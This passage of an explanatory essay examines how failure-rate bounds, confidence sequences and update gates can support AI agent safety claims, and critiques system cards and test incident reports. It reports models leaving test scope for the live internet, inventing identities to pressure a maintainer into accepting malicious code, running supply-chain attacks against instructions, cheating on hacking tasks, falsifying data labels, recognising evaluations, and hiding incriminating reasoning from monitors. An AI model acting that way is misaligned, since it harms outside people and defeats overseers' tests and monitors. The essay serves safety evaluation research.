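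The safety standard also has to stay fixed across updates. If each version is allowed to fail up to 10 per cent more often than the one before, twenty updates can multiply the failure rate by 6.7. According to Wu and colleagues, earlier researchers studying medical prediction software called this gradual decline "bio-creep". Requiring every update to improve an average score does not prevent the decline, because an agent can write better code on average while deleting the wrong files more often.

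### Testing a repair on the tests that exposed the fault

Suppose the agent fails six of 2,995 test runs, which supports a bound of about 0.004. The developers study the six failures, write a patch and run the same requests again without a failure. The zero-failure formula now gives 0.001. But a patch that merely recognised those six requests would produce the same result without changing the failure rate on new requests. The formula assumes that the developers finished the version before the tester drew the requests, but here they used the results on those requests to write the patch. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* describes a critique which found that most edits to agents' harnesses "memorize fixes rather than distilling strategies".

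Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how large the error can be. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, which were kept back for testing. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin toss, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50 per cent. They built a classifier from 500 attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets, and its measured accuracy on the same holdout set was over 63 per cent. If a classifier is chosen without looking at the holdout set, Hoeffding's inequality limits the overestimate to 1.2 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence.

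Their remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which answers questions about the holdout set without showing it to anyone. It compares a classifier's average score on the training data with its average on the holdout data. If the two are close, it returns the training average, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout set. Otherwise it returns the holdout average plus random noise and deducts one from a budget, and it stops answering when the budget runs out. In the experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false 63 per cent, but with settings the proof does not cover. For twenty questions answered to within one percentage point, with 95 per cent confidence and a budget of one, the theorem requires more than 100 million holdout examples.

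A method that needs less test data is to tell the developers only whether each version passed. After H tests there are at most 2^H possible records of passes and failures, and each record leads the developers to one next version. Renggli and colleagues therefore divide δ by 2^H, which covers every version the developers might have submitted. They also show that dividing by H is enough if the test set is retired as soon as a version passes. Until then every answer has been "fail", so there is only one possible record at each step. The developers can use the retired set themselves.

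For the coding agent, dividing δ by 2^20 raises the requirement to about 16,850 clean runs per version. Twenty versions could share one set of requests of that size instead of using about 120,000 fresh ones. This saves work in classification, where people label each example once and can use the label for every version. But an agent does something new each time, so someone has to grade every run of every version, about 337,000 runs compared with 120,000 with fresh requests. If requests are easy to collect, fresh ones are the better choice. Developers also can't repair much if they learn only that a version failed, so they need a separate collection of tests whose failures they can study.

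### Confidence sequences

Once a version is in use, its developer will want to check the results as they come in. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains that an ordinary confidence interval is not valid if an analyst keeps recalculating it and stops when the data look right. A confidence sequence allows this because it is a series of intervals, one after each observation, that all contain the true value simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) showed that these intervals are less than twice as wide as ordinary ones over a very large range of sample sizes. Wald's sequential test similarly allows repeated checking when the choice is between two stated failure rates.

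*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) builds a confidence sequence by dividing δ among the looks at the data. When failures are rare, dividing δ among the possible numbers of failures gives a tighter bound. The tester uses the Clopper–Pearson bound with an allowance of δ/2 before any failure, δ/6 after one, and δ/[(k + 1)(k + 2)] after k.

Extra looks do not raise the probability of a false bound while the failure count stays the same. The zero-failure bound falls with each clean run, and at some run it first drops below the true p. It can be false only if the agent has had no failures through that run, which has a probability of at most δ/2 however often the tester looks. The same reasoning applies to every other count. A bound of 0.001 then requires 3,688 clean runs instead of 2,995, or about 6,850 runs with one failure instead of 4,740. This method also makes valid the plan, described earlier,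 in which a tester extends a zero-failure test after seeing a failure.

When the failure probability changes over time, a confidence sequence of the kind Howard and colleagues describe covers its average over the runs so far. Suppose an agent completes a million runs with a failure probability of 0.0001, and an update then raises it to 0.01. After 10,000 more runs, the average is still only about 0.0002. A bound of 0.001 on the average still holds, even though the current version fails one time in a hundred. The developer therefore has to start a new sequence after each update, with its own share of δ.

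Live monitoring, like random audits and adaptive conformal inference, reveals a fault only after it has caused a failure. So if a single failure could do irreparable harm, the evidence of safety has to come from tests before release.

### Gumbau Mezquita's model of self-modification

Gumbau Mezquita considers systems that produce their own next version. Every program has a number, and self-modification is a computable function Φ that maps each program's number to that of the next. A system is then a sequence of programs x₀, x₁ = Φ(x₀), x₂ = Φ(x₁) and so on, with the same safety property for every program.

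The first result is that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether applying Φ would change its safety status. This holds if Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, a program that never produces any output counts as unsafe, and Φ leaves that program unsafe. If the effect of Φ depends only on what a program does, keeping the same safety status under Φ is a non-trivial semantic property, so Rice's theorem applies.

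Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can decide whether the next program will be safe, even given that the current one is safe. This does not follow, and an example in the same paper contradicts it. There, a program is safe if it halts on every input, and the update Φ turns every program into one that halts on no input except possibly 0. The next program is therefore never safe, so an algorithm can decide correctly by always answering "no".

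The paper also claims that lasting safety can be certified only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing. This is true only if there are no limits on what the system can change. If the coding agent can rewrite its instructions but not the operating-system permissions that confine it to its folder, it can keep changing forever without deleting a file outside that folder, provided the permissions work.

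The second result concerns a verifier that tests the system on a finite set of inputs at each stage and certifies it if its behaviour on all of them is correct. Gumbau Mezquita proves that for any such verifier there is a self-modifying system that passes at every stage and violates the safety property at every stage. Each version of this system behaves correctly on the inputs that the verifier will examine at that stage and incorrectly on all the others.

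This requires the system to be built around a list of tests fixed in advance. As with Agarwal's trilemma, the argument does not apply if testers draw secret inputs at random after the developer has frozen the version. Gumbau Mezquita objects that certifying a system at 99.9 per cent confidence after every change creates a "silent reliability risk" because failures can lie just outside the tests, but a bound of ε already allows for such failures.

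The construction resembles two real situations. A developer may train a system on a published benchmark, and a system with evaluation awareness may recognise tests by their style without knowing the exact inputs.

### Updates behind a gate

Gumbau Mezquita leaves designers several options. They can limit Φ to a small set of permitted changes, stop the system after each change until a verifier has checked it, or accept an inexact guarantee. The paper acknowledges that no general theorem can settle whether a particular system will ever fall into the gap it describes.

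A developer can combine the last two options by freezing each new version, testing it on fresh random inputs and releasing it only if it passes. The developer already has the next version and does not need to predict it, so the undecidability of prediction is not an obstacle. The theorems' assumptions therefore fit such gated updates poorly.

They fit better when an agent edits its own instructions or memory after every task. Each version then does only one task, and testing it thousands of times would take thousands of times as much work as the task itself. According to *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026), some current systems check a change for regressions before adopting it. But a check on a few dozen tasks cannot show that rare failures have stayed rare.

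Alternatively, the tester can treat the whole learning process as the system. The tester starts 2,995 independent copies of the agent and lets each work through 1,000 tasks, modifying itself as it goes. If no copy fails, then with 95 per cent confidence the chance that a copy fails anywhere in its first 1,000 tasks is at most 0.001. The test takes nearly three million task runs, and the bound covers only agents that start from the same point and are given similar tasks.

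The bound does not depend on how the agent learns. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) proves that certain distribution-free learning guarantees survive self-modification only if the VC dimension of the set of models the agent can reach stays below a fixed limit. A test on fresh data does not require this limit.

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, argues that many gates must eventually reject nearly all good changes. Suppose a gate scores each proposed change, and safe changes score on average one standard deviation higher than unsafe ones. If its probabilities of accepting an unsafe change must sum to no more than 1 across a million proposals, it can accept only about 87 in a million safe changes. The calculation uses the same formula as the worst case for evaluation awareness, Φ(d − t), where Φ is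 the cumulative normal distribution.

The conclusion depends on the gate never getting better at telling safe changes from unsafe ones. A gate that tests each candidate can improve by running more tests, and the thousandth release needed less than five times as many tests as the first. Scrivens also shows that a gate avoids the limit if it accepts only changes it can prove safe. In an experiment on GPT-2, an early language model, such a gate accepted 35.2 per cent of safe changes, although the proof relied on estimated constants.

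*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) points out that when a system adopts a change, the change can alter the conditions in which the system operates. The tests that justified the change may then no longer represent those conditions, and running more tests does not remove this problem. The paper adds a correction for this shift but does not prove that the combined method is safe, and its gate may reject changes indefinitely.

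All these methods also require that the system cannot modify the gate. The survey *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) recommends keeping evaluators, audit logs and permission boundaries where the agent cannot modify them. Wu and colleagues likewise prevent the system from modifying the evaluator, the test data and the record of the error budget. If the agent could edit that record, it could set the count back to one and retry a rejected change until the change passed by luck.

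## What current safety claims about AI systems rest on

Makers of aircraft and industrial control systems also have to show that catastrophic failures are rarer than testing alone could confirm. Their regulators set numerical targets, and testing supplies only part of the evidence that a product meets them. AI developers publish many test results, but usually without a target and often without the details needed to calculate a bound on the failure rate.

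### Numerical targets in aviation and industry

Regulators based civil aviation's limit of one failure in a billion flight hours for each catastrophic failure condition on past accident rates. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to have no more than one accident of this kind in ten million hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred failure conditions that could destroy it and divided the allowance equally among them, which gives each a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

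To show that a design meets the limit, engineers work out which combinations of component failures would cause a catastrophe. They take failure rates from service records, multiply the rates of components that would have to fail together, and look for anything, such as a shared power supply, that could disable them all at once.

This calculation does not include a failure rate for software. DO-178C, the aviation software standard, sorts programs into five levels by the harm a fault could cause. At the strictest level, developers must meet 71 objectives, such as tracing each requirement to code and tests, and showing that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The standard makes clear that reaching a level does not imply any particular failure rate. The aircraft's figure of 10⁻⁹ therefore depends on a judgement that this process makes software faults rare enough to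 leave out.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sets limits for four safety integrity levels. Systems that act only when needed, such as an emergency shut-off valve, have a limit per demand, while systems that work continuously have a limit per hour. The last column gives the number of clean tests that would show with 95 per cent confidence that a system meets the per-demand limit:

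| Level | Failures per demand, below | Dangerous failures per hour, below | Clean test demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁵ | 29 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ | 299 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 10⁻⁷ | 2,995 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 10⁻⁸ | 29,956 |

Testing alone can support the per-demand limits if the tests are realistic. The hourly limits are much harder to support this way, since even level 1 takes about 300,000 hours without a failure, or 34 years on one machine. The standard calls for a calculated failure rate for hardware that wears out at random, but it mainly prescribes development methods for design errors and software bugs.

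AI developers cannot combine evidence in this way. Nobody can trace a requirement to particular weights in a language model, so the design offers little support for a claim that the failure rate is low. No widely adopted standard limits how often a general-purpose agent may exceed its instructions. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from tests.

### Claims that compare one model with another

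Agarwal examines four safety claims published in 2022 and 2023: that GPT-4 was 82 per cent less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content, that Gemini Ultra achieved top scores on safety benchmarks, that InstructGPT was more helpful, truthful and harmless than GPT-3, and that models trained with Anthropic's Constitutional AI method were broadly safe across a set of tests. Agarwal accepts that each claim accurately describes its tests, but points out that none certifies behaviour on all inputs.

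None of the developers had claimed to do that. A more practical shortcoming is that the claims give no failure rate. If GPT-3.5 failed on one prompt in ten, an 82 per cent reduction would leave GPT-4 failing on about one in 56. If GPT-3.5 failed on one in a thousand, the same reduction would leave GPT-4 failing on about one in 5,600, a rate a hundred times lower.

Agarwal proposes that every safety claim should state which inputs it covers, the error rate it allows, the specification it uses and what it does not cover. This list includes much of what a statistical guarantee states, but omits the confidence level, the horizon and the reliability of the grader.

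### What the GPT-6 Astra system card specifies

A system card is a developer's report on the tests it ran before releasing a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains far more numbers than Agarwal's four claims, though many of them are still comparisons with an earlier model. The table shows what its text specifies about five results:

| Result for Astra | Source of the inputs | Sample size | Interval | Horizon |
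|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe misbehaviour flagged in 0.063% of simulated coding tasks | Past work by OpenAI staff | 54,218 | Not given | One turn |
| No attacks on a planted target | The hardest problems in a hacking benchmark | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Harmful outcomes in 3.0% of office tasks | Simulated workplaces, made deliberately difficult | Not given | Not given | Not given |
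| False data labels in 0.17% of runs | One simulated research task | 10,000 | Not given | Not given |
| Hidden instructions succeed in 8.5% of cases | 1,810 selected attacks | 1,810 | Not given | 15 attempts |

The coding result comes closest to a statistical guarantee. OpenAI reran its staff's past coding tasks in a simulation, as Williams and colleagues had done, and had Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new final turn. A monitoring model flagged severe misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without permission, in 34 of Astra's 54,218 turns and 73 of Sol's. The 95 per cent Clopper–Pearson interval for Astra's rate is 0.043 to 0.088 per cent.

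That interval covers only chance variation in the number of flags. OpenAI identified misbehaviour by having the monitor judge each model's written reasoning, and according to the same card, Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. If the monitor caught 80 per cent of Sol's failures but only 37 per cent of Astra's, the two models would have failed equally often. The card gives no error rate for the monitor on these tasks, so readers cannot tell how much of the improvement is real.

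The result also covers only a single turn. If each turn had an independent 0.063 per cent chance of a flag, about 1.2 per cent of 20-turn sessions would contain at least one flag. OpenAI cautions that its staff's tasks differ from those of outside customers, and treats the result as an extra signal about internal risk, not a direct measure of safety after release.

In the hacking test, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4 per cent of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra mounted none. This is good evidence of an improvement, but calculating an upper bound on Astra's attack rate requires the number of runs. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

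In the office tests, Astra disrupted a service in 0.0 per cent of tasks under its basic instructions and in 0.3 per cent when it also received a policy on when to ask for confirmation. The percentages alone do not show whether the policy did some harm or one extra run went wrong. The policy clearly helped Sol, whose overall rate of harmful outcomes fell from 18.8 to 8.0 per cent.

In Apollo Research's test on data labels, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (interval 0.10 to 0.27 per cent) and Sol in 36 of 100 (27 to 46 per cent). Chance cannot explain a difference that large. But across Apollo's tests, references to being evaluated appeared in Astra's reasoning in 41 to 51 per cent of samples, depending on the reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and only three days of testing, the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

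Prompt-injection tests come closer to having a stated horizon, because they specify how many attempts an attacker gets. On attacks selected by the testing company Gray Swan, at least one of 15 attempts succeeded against Astra in an estimated 8.5 per cent of cases, compared with 27.0 per cent for Sol. In OpenAI's own tests, the defence succeeded on 99.79 per cent of queries. If attempts were independent, an attacker would still have about a 3 per cent chance of at least one success in 15 attempts and about a 50 per cent chance in 330.

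Elsewhere, the card gives 95 per cent confidence intervals for how often the models refuse a fixed set of known jailbreaks. Attacker models wrote those prompts to defeat earlier OpenAI models, so the intervals do not apply to ordinary requests or new attacks. OpenAI chose difficult cases for its tests based on real conversations, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

The missing horizons also matter for tests of ability. AISI, the UK government's testing institute, reports that raising the cap on an agent's computing budget changes how capable it appears and how difficult a task it can solve. A test with a small budget may therefore understate what the same agent could do with a larger one.

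### Ten of 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* describes the setting of a July 2026 test in unusual detail. The institute set seven models a hacking challenge on two cyber ranges (simulated computer networks). In 10 of 122 runs, an agent went beyond the scope of the test and acted on the live internet against real people or organisations.

In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

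Ten out of 122 is 8.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 4 to 15 per cent. This rate applies to a particular setting, in which AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters for dangerous hacking activity. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the permitted scope. The instructions named the networks that the agents could attack but, according to OpenAI, did not specify which uses of the open internet were allowed. AISI says that it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

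The overall rate also depends on which models AISI happened to test most:

| Model | Affected runs | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| The other five together | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

If all 122 runs had used Mythos 5 and its rate had stayed the same, about 26 would have been affected. The 8.2 per cent figure describes the mix of models actually used and does not predict the behaviour of any one model.

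Even for the mixture, the interval is probably too narrow, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. If this dependence halved the effective sample size, the interval would widen to about 3 to 18 per cent. The formula also assumes that testers define a failure before they see the results, but AISI began counting these actions only after its security team had noticed one. Starting a count because an event has just happened tends to make the event look more common than it is.

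The incident is still serious because one confirmed attempt shows that a model can behave this way. The weaknesses in the sample affect only the estimate of how often it does.

AISI then built a simulation based on such incidents, in which language models imitated every tool and there was no access to a real network. It switched off OpenAI's hacking filters for these tests too. In September it announced that Astra had completed a supply-chain attack, meaning an attack on software that the target depends on, in 29.2 per cent of runs. The rate was 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

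That account gives no sample sizes, so it is hard to judge how precise the percentages are. A rate of 29.2 per cent could come from 14 runs out of 48, with an interval of 17 to 44 per cent, or from 140 out of 480, with an interval of 25 to 33 per cent.

The system card gives sample sizes for AISI's supply-chain evaluation, but for a rate other than 29.2 per cent. Astra carried out attacks in 60 of 499 samples (12.0 per cent, interval 9 to 15 per cent) when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in scope. When AISI edited the instructions to rule out the internet more explicitly, Astra carried out attacks in 2 of 500 samples (interval 0.05 to 1.4 per cent). The 12.0 and 29.2 per cent figures may come from different sets of scenarios, so it would be wrong to attach the sample size of 499 to the higher one.

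Changing the stated scope reduced the observed rate from 12 per cent to 0.4 per cent, far more than chance could explain. No single number therefore describes how often Astra carries out such attacks. A developer could truthfully quote either rate, and readers would need the exact instructions to know which applied to their own use.

Both rates come from a simulation, and Astra often considered whether its surroundings were real. If it attacks only when it has correctly recognised a simulation, the rates are much weaker evidence about its behaviour on real networks. However, according to the card, other companies' models in earlier incidents described parts of their environment as simulated and then took real actions outside their scope, so a model's statement that a target is fake does not guarantee that it is.

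### When the test setting is not what the testers assumed

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, warns that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. Several cases in 2026 showed that testers can also be wrong about the conditions of their own tests, which is a more basic problem.

In July, AI agents broke out of an internal OpenAI hacking evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the systems of outside organisations during evaluations. Anthropic explains in a later assessment of four incidents that the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. In both cases, "runs in an isolated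 environment" would have been an incorrect description of the test distribution, however carefully the bound was calculated.

Anthropic searched its records for similar cases. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents and nothing else of similar or worse severity. Finding four out of four is a weak test of the search, because it shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the search catches at least 47 per cent of such cases. Even that figure assumes that the known incidents are typical of those the search might miss and that nobody designed the search around them.

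A later AISI test used Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it completed. Twelve successes in 12 runs give 95 per cent confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate is at least 78 per cent.

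But the agents had a better starting position than AISI intended. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), an error in the network's router let them reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The 78 per cent figure therefore applies to an attacker who already has that access. No security staff were watching the network, and one of its Windows protections was off. AISI plans to test starting positions inside and outside the network separately.

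The grader can also misclassify behaviour. AISI found that every model it tested on hacking tasks sometimes attempted to cheat, which it defines as using an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to reach the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 per cent of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). A grader that checks only whether the agent found the hidden answer will count successful cheating as hacking skill, and a safety test that checks only the final answer will miss the violation.

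### Safety cases and confidence in an argument

Test results need a lot of interpretation, so some researchers want developers to present them inside a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Nuclear and railway engineers have used safety cases for decades. A statistical bound can support one step. In other steps, the developer argues that the tests resemble deployment, that the grader works and that nobody has changed the system since testing.

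Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, asked how confident a decision-maker should be in a safety case's conclusion. They applied an existing method, Assurance 2.0, to an example inability argument about misuse for hacking. An inability argument claims that a model is safe to release because it lacks the skill to cause serious harm.

It can be difficult to put numbers on confidence in a safety argument, although trying to do so could improve the argument. One difficulty is combining the confidence in each step. If a conclusion needs ten claims to be true and an assessor is 95 per cent sure of each, the probability that all ten are true is 60 per cent if the claims are independent. If the assessor doesn't know how the claims are related, the probability could be anywhere from 50 to 95 per cent. An argument with many well-supported steps can therefore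 leave considerable doubt about its conclusion.

Barrett and colleagues estimated confidence in the individual claims by adapting the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. They used language models in place of all the experts, which makes the procedure easier to repeat and inspect but does not make the estimates accurate. Language models trained on similar text may share the same mistaken assumption, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts. Barrett and colleagues also proposed a way to prioritise possible objections to the argument for investigation, which is useful even to someone who distrusts the confidence estimates.

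An assessor's 95 per cent confidence in a safety claim is a degree of belief about that one claim. Nobody can check it by repeating a test, unlike the 95 per cent confidence level of a Clopper–Pearson interval.

Inability arguments also become outdated quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, which could have supported a claim that models of its generation cannot take over a well-defended network. The two Astra models then succeeded in every completed run. AISI adds that better software around the model, a bigger budget or human guidance might improve the results further, so a failed attack shows only that the model did not succeed with the software, budget and guidance it had.

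### Whether to ask for numbers

The main argument for numerical claims is that people can detect when they are wrong. Williams and colleagues could discover their 21-fold underestimate only because they had made a numerical forecast. If they had predicted only that such behaviour would be "rare", the real rate would have agreed with the prediction. With numbers, a regulator can also compare a claim with a limit, and a buyer can calculate how many failures to expect from a million uses.

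Opponents of numerical safety targets worry that a precise figure will draw attention away from the assumptions behind it. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments and showed that they could give implausible results. They found little evidence that any method was trustworthy enough to help decide whether to put a critical system into service. A numerical target also gives developers a reason to choose tests that are easy to pass or properties that are easy to count. Aviation regulators, who have far more experience with safety targets than AI developers, still decline to assign a failure rate to software.

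These objections are strong against stating a single probability that an AI system is safe, because that figure would have to combine test results with judgements about deployment, attackers and possible deception. Most of those judgements aren't based on data. The objections are much weaker against reporting what happened in a test, such as that a monitor flagged 34 of 54,218 turns. That report requires no judgement about the future, and a reader who distrusts the monitor can adjust the figure.

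Full reporting would also take little extra work. Testers already know how many runs they made, where the inputs came from and when each run stopped, and anyone can calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval from the counts in seconds. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that ends an evaluation once its estimates are precise or stable enough, so at least some testers already track their uncertainty. When a tool stops a test because of the results so far, the published interval has to account for that, as a confidence sequence does.

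Measuring the grader's error rate takes more work, because people have to examine a sample of runs, including ones the grader passed. Without that rate, the number of flags a developer publishes could fall either because its model has improved or because the model has become better at hiding its failures.
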